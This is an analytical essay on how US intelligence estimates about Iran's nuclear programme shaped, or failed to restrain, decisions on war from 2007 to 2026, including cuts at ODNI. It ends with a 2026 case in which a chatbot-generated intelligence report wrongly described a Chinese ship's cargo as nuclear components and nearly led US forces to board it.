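Common Dreams' *How an Iran War Was Averted* (2016) quotes Bush's complaint in his memoir that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". Bush asked how he could explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. He had given Olmert a similar reason for not bombing the Syrian reactor, but in that case the agencies had voiced their doubts only in private.

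The Common Dreams article is by Ray McGovern, a former CIA analyst and a fierce critic of Bush. He claims that Bush and Cheney were planning a war for 2008 and that the estimate played a key part in preventing it. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, thought publication had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. The estimate also seemed to have an immediate effect on what officials said in public. They had routinely mentioned that force remained an option, but the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, left this out of a speech on Iran a few days after the release.

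These accounts show that the estimate made a strike harder to justify, but not that Bush was about to order one. Ynet's *Bush admits considered attack on Iran* reports that he had told the Pentagon to study what a strike would require but regarded military action as his last resort. Presidents often ask for such plans. General John Sattler, who directed strategic planning for the Joint Staff, said that the estimate had not changed any of the Pentagon's plans.

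Several other things made a war unlikely. American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Time reported that the military did not want another conflict. Gates had told senators at his 2006 confirmation hearing that attacking Iran would be "an absolute last resort", according to a transcript published by the Carnegie Endowment. In 2008 he advised Bush that an American or Israeli attack would guarantee that Iran developed nuclear weapons, according to IranWire. Bush had also just declined to bomb Syria's reactor, a single building his analysts were sure about. Iran's facilities would have been a much harder target, and Iran was far more able to retaliate.

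Bush's memoir is the best evidence of how he saw the estimate, but it may overstate the estimate's effect. By 2010 some of his supporters wanted to know why he had left Iran's centrifuges running, and the estimate let him put the responsibility on the intelligence agencies.

Still, Bush's refusal over Syria suggests one way the estimate could have made a difference. If Fingar had sent the June draft forward, the agencies would have given Bush the clear statement about Iran that he had lacked about Syria. The final estimate removed a justification that Bush might have used in a later crisis, even if he had no plan to use it in December 2007.

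As an invented example, suppose there was a 10% chance that Bush would attack Iran before he left office, and publishing the estimate cut it to 2%. Publication would have removed most of the risk, but war would have been unlikely even without it. McGovern's claim holds only if the chance of an attack without publication was close to 100%, and the public evidence does not support that.

### Publication as a brake

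In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Micah Zenko recalls urging the administration in August 2006, before the agencies wrote the 2007 estimate, to publish the main findings and dissents of an estimate on Iran. He argued that a president who wanted to attack should first have to give the public a convincing reason. Journalists were already receiving selective leaks, which readers could not check against what the agencies as a whole believed.

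Publishing an intelligence estimate restrains a leader only if the analysts are less alarmed than the leader. A published false alarm can make an attack easier, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq did, so the value of publishing depends on whether the judgments are accurate and published with the analysts' doubts. The 2007 release included the footnote, the confidence levels and the disagreements between agencies, although few people seem to have read those parts.

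A published estimate also constrains other governments less. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had apparently stopped its military programme for a time in 2003, but said Israel believed Iran had since resumed it, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2007). Israel did not need the American agencies' agreement to attack, though it would have wanted American help.

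The Middle East Forum's critique, *That NIE Makes War against Iran More Likely*, sets out three possible outcomes: Iran could give up its programme under pressure, others could stop it by force, or it could get the bomb. It argues that if the estimate convinced Iranians they were safe from attack, they would not give in, leaving force as the only option for a president who refused to accept an Iranian bomb. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that pressure on Iran could not recover.

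Future presidents may not face the same constraint. McConnell concluded from the episode that agencies should try never to have unclassified key judgments, and Fingar told Bruno that he hoped the public would not see later estimates. Their reluctance is understandable, since critics attacked analysts by name. But if estimates stay secret, the public will learn the agencies' views only when officials choose to disclose them.

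### The critics and the drafters

Most readers took the first clause to mean that Iran's nuclear programme had ended. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, asked why the agencies had put it first if it was not their most important point. He said they had overstepped their role if they meant to change policy, and had been careless if they did not foresee the effect. Treverton thinks Bolton's criticism was overheated but not wrong. He suggests that the key judgments should have opened with a plain warning that they did not cover the civil enrichment programme.

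Fingar conceded part of this. He told Bruno that he would have made the same judgments but framed them differently had he expected anyone outside government to read them. He would have explained that Iran had stopped work only on the device itself, and that it was still learning to make the fissile material a bomb needs and developing a missile to carry it.

Critics, including Phillips (2008) in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, complained that the agencies had ignored Iran's missiles. Fingar replied that the full document dealt at length with missiles and enrichment, and that "you can't fit the whole book on the book jacket". This answers the charge against the analysts, but the public could read only the published summary.

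Others thought the analysts had set out to obstruct Bush. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) described a "relentless guerrilla campaign" by analysts against him. The drafts are strong evidence against this, because analysts with that aim would hardly have written a June version that supported Bush's position. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, also said he had questioned the two main authors over several afternoons and made them prove their case. The White House itself ordered the release, though it declined to take responsibility at the time. Fingar disclosed the order in a lecture at Stanford in 2009, and Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009) treated the disclosure as news.

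In the same lecture, Fingar said the estimate was meant to tell policymakers "you appear to have a diplomatic or non-military option". That message comes close to advice, but it also follows from the factual judgment that Iran had responded to pressure once, and analysts would have been wrong to leave that judgment out.

In The Washington Post (2007), Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, objected to the estimate. The agencies had attributed Iran's caution in 2003 to the scrutiny that followed the exposure of its secret sites in 2002. Kissinger suggested that Iran had become cautious because American troops had overthrown the governments of two of its neighbours. Both may have contributed, but the difference matters because Kissinger's explanation gives more credit to the threat of force and implies that Iran might resume its weapons work once American forces were tied down in Iraq.

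Several critics asked how soon the agencies would notice if Iran restarted its nuclear weapons program. The agencies had taken about four years to detect the halt, and the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would detect a restart quickly.

### Allies and sanctions

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush said publicly that Iran had been dangerous before the estimate and still was. In private, he told Saudi leaders that he was as angry about it as they were, according to the Iran Times. emptywheel's *Bush's Empire* (2008) relays a report by the journalist Michael Hirsh that Bush all but disowned the estimate in talks with Olmert. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said within days that Iran remained a threat.

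European leaders objected mainly to the conclusion people might draw from the estimate. Iran was still enriching uranium, and they wanted to keep up the pressure. Bush wrote that support for new sanctions faded among Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Gates told the journalist David Sanger in early 2008 that sanctions had become harder because "people figured, well the military option is now off the table" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2010).

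Gates had been more positive in December 2007, when he told reporters that the estimate "validates the administration's strategy" of diplomatic and economic pressure, according to DVIDS's *Gates*. In his memoir, quoted in a CIA review of the book, he called it a "self-inflicted, grievous blow" and said he believed that no single estimate had done more harm to American security and diplomatic efforts. The later view is probably franker, since in 2007 he was defending a policy in public.

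Even so, the "no single estimate" claim is hard to defend, because the 2002 estimate on Iraq had helped to justify a war. The Security Council adopted a third round of sanctions in March 2008, three months after the release, and much tougher ones in June 2010. The estimate may have delayed or weakened the third round, but it did not end the campaign. Sanger noted a paradox, since publishing the news that pressure had worked reduced the pressure.

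### What later evidence showed

The Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010) found that senior American officials still endorsed the estimate's main judgment in 2010, when the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency added that "we don't know what we don't know". Fingar writes that new intelligence has confirmed the findings several times, though he is assessing his own work. Evidence from outside the American agencies is a better test of the findings.

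One of the estimate's lesser-known judgments was that Iran had probably not restarted covert enrichment work by mid-2007. This came into doubt in September 2009, when the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, but satellite photographs showed that construction at the site had resumed in 2006. If Iran already meant the tunnels for centrifuges, the judgment was wrong, although the agencies had correctly expected Iran to prefer secret sites for making weapons-grade uranium.

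Inspectors also found signs that some weapons research continued after the halt. The Washington Examiner's *What Will It Take to Kill the 2007 National "Intelligence" Estimate* quotes a New York Times account of a 2010 IAEA report, which concluded that weapons-related activity had apparently continued "beyond 2004". In November 2011 the IAEA set out its evidence, describing a structured weapons programme, the Amad Plan, which senior officials had ordered their staff to stop in late 2003. It also had indications that some relevant work went on afterwards and might still be continuing. The agency drew partly on intelligence from its member states, so its agreement that the programme was halted in 2003 was not fully independent of the American judgment.

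In December 2015 the IAEA concluded in its final assessment that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and some uncoordinated work later. None of it had gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009.

Israel obtained the most direct evidence in January 2018, when its agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about 55,000 pages of documents and a similar volume of digital files. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them that April as proof that Iran had lied about its past, but Iran called them forgeries. The material described a plan to build five warheads, which supports the agencies' high confidence that Iran had a weapons programme before 2003. Porter had doubted the evidence for such a programme, arguing that the 2001 and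 2005 estimates had reversed the burden of proof.

Documents from the archive cast doubt on the word "halted". In October 2018 David Albright, the former weapons inspector, and two co-authors published documents in which Iranian officials discussed dividing the programme into open and secret parts in 2003. They concluded that Iran had reorganised its weapons work instead of ending it. Israel chose which documents to release, and plans to continue do not show how much work followed. But the files do suggest that Iran's leaders wanted to preserve the programme's expertise, which fits the agencies' judgment that Iran was keeping its options open.

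The evidence as a whole supports the claim that Iran stopped its organised effort to build a bomb in 2003, but not that all the work stopped. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which had only moderate confidence that the halt covered everything, were closest to the truth. In March 2025, three months before the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, American agencies were still telling Congress that Iran had not restarted the programme.

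## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attack after President Trump said Gabbard was wrong. A very similar judgment in 2007 had made it harder for President Bush to use force.

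### What each side claimed

Gabbard (2025), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, gave the US intelligence agencies' joint view that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public, which probably emboldened officials who wanted them. In the same paragraph as her main judgment, she also called Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. The 2007 estimate, by contrast, had explained only in a footnote that the halt did not cover declared enrichment.

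The stockpile was the strongest reason for alarm. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but reaching 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the enrichment work required. By the agency's figure of about 42 kilograms per bomb, Iran had enough for ten if enriched further. A 2015 agreement, by then defunct, had limited Iran to 3.67%, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes.

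When Israel attacked on 13 June, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months, and that it had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn its uranium into weapons. American officials told journalists that the material Israel had shared pointed to research that would shorten the path to a bomb, but not to a decision to build one.

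The IAEA could not assure anyone that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. But a few days into the war the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

Trump sided with Israel. When asked about Gabbard's testimony on 17 June, he said "I don't care what she said" and that Iran was "very close" to a weapon, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*. Three days later, a reporter said that Trump's own intelligence agencies had no evidence Iran was building a bomb and asked what intelligence he had that it was. Trump answered that the agencies were wrong, and when the reporter mentioned Gabbard, he said "She's wrong", according to PolitiFact. Gabbard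 then said that she and the president agreed, and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembling one.

On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later. By official counts, the twelve days of fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

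### Programme, speed and risk

The debate over Iran involved three questions: whether Iran had a weapons programme, how fast it could build a weapon if it chose to, and whether waiting was too dangerous. Politicians argued as if the only question was whether Iran was close to a bomb.

US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had no nuclear weapons programme, and the IAEA had no proof that it did. Israel said Iran was starting one. The agencies have not publicly withdrawn their judgment. ABC News reported that when a congressman pressed Gabbard in March 2026 on whether she still held to it, she replied that "context matters" and that she stood by the agencies' assessment.

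How fast Iran could build a weapon depends on what counts as one. Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* cites experts who thought the last step of enrichment could take weeks under ideal conditions, and a working weapon months or longer. In June 2025, officials told CNN that American analysts thought Iran was up to three years from a bomb it could deliver to a target. Netanyahu's "months" and the analysts' "three years" may not conflict, because a crude device in a tunnel takes much less work to build than a warhead on a missile.

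Gabbard could claim to agree with Trump because Iran could be able to build a weapon in months without actually building one. But the reporter had asked Trump whether Iran was building a weapon, and on that question he contradicted his agencies without offering evidence.

Intelligence analysts cannot settle whether waiting was too dangerous, because the answer depends on how likely Iran's leaders were to change their minds, whether anyone would notice in time, and how bad an Iranian bomb would be compared with a war.

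### An attack without a false alarm

A state can know exactly what its rival is doing and attack anyway. Suppose Israel is certain that Iran is not building a bomb today. Let d be the chance that Iran's leaders decide to build one in the next few years, and m the chance that, if they do, nobody notices in time to stop them. L is again the loss if the danger becomes real, and C is the loss from attacking a country that has no weapons programme. If Israel waits, its expected loss is dmL, leaving aside the cost of stopping a bomb that it does notice. If it attacks, it loses C and faces new values of the two chances, d′ and m′. Attacking is better when:

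(dm − d′m′)L > C

Suppose L is ten times C and there is a 20% chance that Iran decides to build. If inspectors visit almost daily and a weapon takes a year, outsiders might miss only one attempt in four. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5C, so Israel should wait even if bombing would end the danger. If the last steps take only weeks and Iran has hidden sites, outsiders might miss three attempts in four. The expected loss from waiting rises to 1.5C, and an attack would be worthwhile if it ended the danger.

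Iran's decisions about weapons are the same in both cases. The argument for attacking tripled in strength because Iran's capability grew, which made a future decision to build weapons harder to detect. An attacker that reasons this way doesn't need a false alarm to strike, and better intelligence about Iran's current activity would not stop it.

The attack also has to reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile. Suppose that bombing slows enrichment, which lowers the chance of missing an attempt from 75% to 40%, but convinces more Iranian leaders that they need a bomb, which raises the chance of a decision to build one from 20% to 30%. The danger then falls only from 15% to 12%, which is worth 0.3C to the attacker, too little to justify the attack. The numbers are invented, but the two effects are not. Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak by starting or expanding a secret programme, and American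 analysts warned of a similar effect in Iran before the 2026 war.

Capability is a worse reason to attack an AI project than a uranium program. Uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian use, so Iran's stockpile was itself a reason for suspicion. A country with enough advanced chips to serve hundreds of millions of customers would have ordinary reasons for owning them, yet it could switch many of those chips to a dangerous training run within weeks. Rivals that attacked on capability alone would always have a reason to attack every large AI power.

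### The dispute over the damage

Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Other officials soon gave very different accounts:

| Source | Estimate in June or July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked early report) | Delay of a few months, with low confidence |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | Severe damage, with key sites needing years to rebuild |
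| Pentagon spokesman | Delay of one to two years |
| Rafael Grossi | Some enrichment possible again within months |

Part of this disagreement was about what to measure. Rebuilding Fordow and Natanz might take years, but making one bomb from the surviving uranium, with a few hundred centrifuges in a workshop, might take months. The White House called the Defense Intelligence Agency's report wrong, though "low confidence" was a fair label for an assessment that analysts wrote within days, with no one inside the tunnels. In August the Pentagon dismissed the agency's director, citing a loss of confidence in him. It did not mention the report, so it is uncertain whether the report led to his dismissal.

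Gabbard gave two accounts of the damage in March 2026. In written testimony submitted the evening before a Senate hearing and quoted by Asianet Newsable, she said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. She left that out of her spoken statement (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*) and said that before the new war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage". According to Zeale, when Senator Jon Ossoff read the written sentence back to her, she confirmed that it was the agencies' assessment.

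The two versions could both be true if Iran was clearing rubble or sealing tunnels without restoring any centrifuges. But by then the administration was defending a second war, and the spoken version supported the case for that war much better.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the nuclear facilities damaged in either year. That does not prove the more pessimistic estimates of 2025 were wrong, because they concerned what Iran could do within months, and Iran may have chosen not to try while American and Israeli aircraft could return at any time.

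### Uranium without inspectors

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iran's nuclear sites almost every day. The agency withdrew them by the end of that month because of the danger, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, and Iran has since kept them out of nearly every site except the Bushehr power station. They last visited Bushehr in September 2026.

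On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing before they could. The visit might have shown exactly where the plant was, what state it was in and whether it held any uranium. The agency still did not know any of this in its November 2026 report, according to a Reuters account relayed by Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Diplomats suspect that the plant lies in the tunnels under Isfahan.

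The 440.9 kilograms are also unaccounted for, along with about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. ABC News reported that the near-weapons-grade material is believed to be buried under the bombed sites. Satellites have recorded vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored it, but the images don't show what the vehicles were carrying. Libnanews points out that the 440.9-kilogram figure describes Iran's stockpile on 13 June 2025, not its current one.

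In November Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. This means only that nobody has been able to check. If inspectors cannot visit any site, they will report the same thing whether Iran has moved the uranium to a secret workshop or left it in a collapsed tunnel. The statement is a good reason to worry, but it is not evidence for either possibility. Analysts mistakenly took gaps in Iraq's records of destroyed weapons as a sign that the weapons still existed.

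Iran says it will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. It argues that a country under threat of attack does not have to accept full monitoring, and it accuses Israel and the United States of using the agency's findings as legal cover for bombing. Both attacks followed critical findings by the agency, though this does not show that inspectors helped choose targets. A government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason to keep its sites secret. In September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

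The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American agencies know much less than they would like. Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise that his staff would protect confidential information. The strike on Osirak also left the attacker less able to observe a site that foreigners had visited daily. Losing observation matters more in Iran's case because the uranium already existed.

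### The case for the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Khamenei. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but there was still no settlement in mid-November, and American forces struck targets near the Strait of Hormuz as late as 2 November. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres were part of this war.

The administration gave several reasons for the attack. In January Trump had threatened to strike because Iran was killing protesters. He then turned to nuclear and missile talks, and just before the attack officials began to cite new intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny* describes their claim that Iran meant to build intercontinental missiles able to reach the United States. The claim was based partly on cargo that American forces had seized in December from a ship carrying military-related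 goods from China to Iran.

Officials with access to the intelligence disputed the urgency. The Defense Intelligence Agency had judged in 2025 that missiles able to reach America were years away. After the war began, Gabbard said Iran had technology it could use to develop a viable one before 2035, "should Tehran attempt to pursue that capability". Trump had talked of missiles that could "soon" reach America, but Gabbard's statement, like the nuclear judgment of 2025, described what Iran could do if it chose. Seized parts may show that Iran was interested in longer-range missiles, but not that it was close to having one.

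The White House also claimed that Iran had been about to launch missiles at American forces. The next day Pentagon officials privately told congressional staff that there was no sign of this unless Israel attacked first. CNN and Politico reported the briefing, which Inquisitr's *Pentagon Reveals Shocking Information Regarding Trump’s Attack On Iran* (2026) summarises. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave an account closer to the briefing, saying that Iran planned to hit American forces once Israel had struck and that the United States therefore faced an imminent threat. That threat existed only because Israel was about to attack, so Washington could have tried to remove it by restraining its ally.

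The most candid argument was that Iran should not get the chance to build such missiles or revive its nuclear work, and that the best time to strike was while its economy and government were at their weakest in years. This preventive argument does not depend on intelligence that Iran was about to act. It also removes the usual objection that an attacker should wait for better evidence, because waiting would let the target recover.

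A Pentagon spokesman denied that the objectives or the intelligence had changed. Michael Singh, who worked on the Middle East in George W. Bush's White House, called the administration's explanations inconsistent and often inaccurate but did not think the administration had tried to mislead. There is no public evidence that analysts raised a false alarm, as they did over Iraq. It was mainly political leaders who presented a distant capability as an immediate danger.

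In March 2026, after Joe Kent, a senior aide, had resigned over the war, Gabbard declined to say whether the threat had been imminent. She said that was for the president to decide. Presidents decide how much risk to accept, but whether Iran was preparing an attack was a factual question for her agencies to answer.

Later reports have made the decision look riskier. Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Gabbard had presented a pre-war assessment that Khamenei's death might lead to a more extreme government and a faster pursuit of nuclear weapons. In the terms used above, analysts were warning that an attack would raise d′. Nobody outside Iran can yet tell whether it has, because the inspectors who might notice are no longer there.

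Israel told the United States several times over about a year that Iran planned to assassinate Trump, possibly with a sniper or a knife attack. American agencies could not independently confirm the warnings, according to Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026). The plots may have been real, since Iran had a motive, but Israel also had an interest in keeping Trump hostile to Iran. Israeli officials took some of the warnings straight to senior White House officials, who could then hear them without analysts' doubts.

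In November CNN reported intelligence that Iran was considering using a dirty bomb or chemical weapons to attack American officials in Washington. American officials disagreed about whether Iran had the ability or the intention, and none of the intelligence pointed to an imminent attack. Iran denied the report.

### The offices that write the estimates

The National Intelligence Council, which wrote the 2007 estimate, is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and both have shrunk. In May 2025 Gabbard fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. AP (2025) reported that her office said they opposed Trump, without giving examples, and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. A week earlier ODNI had released a council memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans.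 According to Just Security, Gabbard's chief of staff had told the council to revise the memo so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The revision softened the wording but kept the conclusion.

That August, Gabbard announced a restructuring that would cut ODNI's staff by nearly half. It also moved work from several centres, including the one on weapons proliferation, into the council and another part of the office, according to MeriTalk's *Trump*. ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) presented the plan as a return to the office's core mission of integrating and overseeing intelligence. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that Trump and Gabbard had discussed closing the office, but that her review found it still had an important role.

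Gabbard left in June 2026. Her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, made further cuts. By July ODNI had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 people it employed at the start of Trump's term. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports that about 20 people had left the council, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

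The stated reasons for the cuts deserve some weight. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, argued that ODNI had "grown far beyond its original mandate" (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*), and leading Democrats accepted there was room for some reductions. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) found that many of those Pulte claimed to have fired went back to the CIA or other agencies. A smaller ODNI need not produce worse estimates. But the reasons for trimming a large bureaucracy do not explain emptying its small analytic council, which an official described to Lillis and colleagues as "severely understaffed".

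The CIA's withdrawal may matter more than the headcount. The agency stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in Radar Online's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026). Five current and former officials also told Reuters that the council had not recently focused any assessment on the Iran war. The CIA says it "participates fully", and an ODNI official said that output was close to historical levels. Both statements could be true even if the council has written nothing on Iran.

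Readers learn about disagreements between agencies from jointly written assessments. When the agencies wrote together about Iraq's aluminium tubes, the Energy and State Departments' objections at least appeared in the classified text. A president who reads only the CIA's own assessment may never see other agencies' objections.

These changes make published estimates less able to restrain a leader, but they do not explain why the council's judgment on Iran failed to restrain Trump in June 2025. The council was still fairly intact then, and its judgment was clear, public and recent, but Trump curtly dismissed it. An estimate restrains a leader only if contradicting it would be politically damaging. Bush had felt unable to dismiss the council's judgment on Iran in 2007, soon after the intelligence failure over Iraq. Trump faced a weakened Iran that Israel was already bombing, and he had distrusted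 the agencies since his first term.

The damage from the cuts is more likely to show up in later decisions, when there may be no joint judgment for a journalist to put to the president. Analysts have also seen what happened to Collins. The agencies have not fallen silent. Gabbard's written testimony in March 2026 undercut the nuclear case for the war, but it came more than two weeks after the bombing began. Congress is in a worse position too. According to a Reuters account quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending Congress intelligence reports after the June 2025 strikes, accusing members of leaking.

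Some of this may be reversible. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, a former prosecutor whom the Senate confirmed as director in July 2026, has begun to undo his predecessors' changes. He is asking some dismissed staff to return, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). An intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had also resumed co-authoring some of the council's assessments.

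## The Chinese ship of 2026: a false report written with AI

In spring 2026, during the second war, an analyst's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In the argument over Iran, by contrast, political leaders had mostly made stronger claims than their analysts.

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military and raised immediate alarm.

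According to CNN's account, as reported by Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

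Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship sailed on.

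The report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship would have sounded plausible, because American forces had seized cargo headed from China to Iran a few months earlier. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reported that special operations troops had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods with both civilian and military uses. American officials said the goods were going to companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. According to JNS, the troops destroyed the cargo and let the ship go. By the time the false report appeared, the United States was also at war, partly over Iran's nuclear work.

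### Four unnamed sources

The whole account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. Dozens of outlets carried the story, but nearly all were repeating CNN, so their agreement adds no evidence. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public. CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used or what the ship was carrying.

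The most important missing detail is what the ship carried, because without it nobody outside government can judge how bad the mistake was. If the ship held industrial pumps or high-strength metal, a careful human analyst might also have been suspicious, as CIA analysts were about Iraq's aluminium tubes. If it held furniture, the chatbot had invented the danger. One source called the report "entirely false", which suggests the second case is closer to the truth.

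The same source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment. The November boarding did not start a war, although it is unclear whether that ship was Chinese. Boarding a Chinese vessel by force would have caused a serious crisis with Beijing, but, as Perfil notes, the public evidence cannot show whether it would have led to fighting.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

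Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The senators asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They relied on public reports, so their letter does not corroborate CNN's account. They also wrote that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed the report, but Ynetnews says only that the underlying data came from that command. No inspector general appears to have published any findings.

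### How the chatbot's answer gained authority

Officers who receive a standard intelligence report usually have no time to repeat the work behind it. They take its format as a sign that a trained analyst has examined the sources and that the report has gone through the usual channels. This was reasonable when writing in that format took effort and training, and an analyst who had to describe each source would often notice that one was missing. Software can now produce the format in seconds from any text, so the format is much weaker evidence that anyone has checked the report.

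The analyst therefore used AI twice, and the second use may have done more harm. A commander who received a chatbot's answer pasted into an email would probably have asked where it came from, but The Maritime Executive describes the finished report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate.

The mixture of secret and public data also hid the weakness. Suppose the manifest listed "precision valves", a public trade database showed that the maker also supplied nuclear plants, and an intercept mentioned an urgent delivery to Iran. Each item could be true, and an officer who checked any one of them would find nothing wrong. The error would be the link between them, which the chatbot had supplied and no source had reported. Readers who see that a conclusion draws on signals intelligence may also assume that the secret part proves it, and many of them cannot see the intercept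 to check.

The intelligence community's sourcing standards, which ODNI tightened after Iraq, are meant to expose this kind of gap by tying each important judgment to its source. An accurate source note for the claim about nuclear components would have had to cite the chatbot. It is not publicly known whether the analyst had to follow those standards or whether the analyst left the note out.

### The checks that failed and the one that worked

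The analyst was the first safeguard and did not catch the error. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. Any review the report had before it went out also missed the mistake. The commands that received the report then planned an operation before anyone went back to the original data.

Officials caught the error when they reread the intelligence about the manifest and saw that it did not support the conclusion. The CIA could have caught its mistakes about the tubes and the Niger papers just as simply in 2002.

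This case doesn't show that the system worked. Officials found the mistake when aircraft were already in the air, and it isn't known whether a rule required them to look again or someone was simply curious. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and outsiders cannot tell how many the military caught, or how late.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that people directly supervised the chatbot throughout. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that it is enough to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each important step. People approved every step, but their approval was useful only when someone looked at the evidence instead of the finished report.

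### The push for wider use

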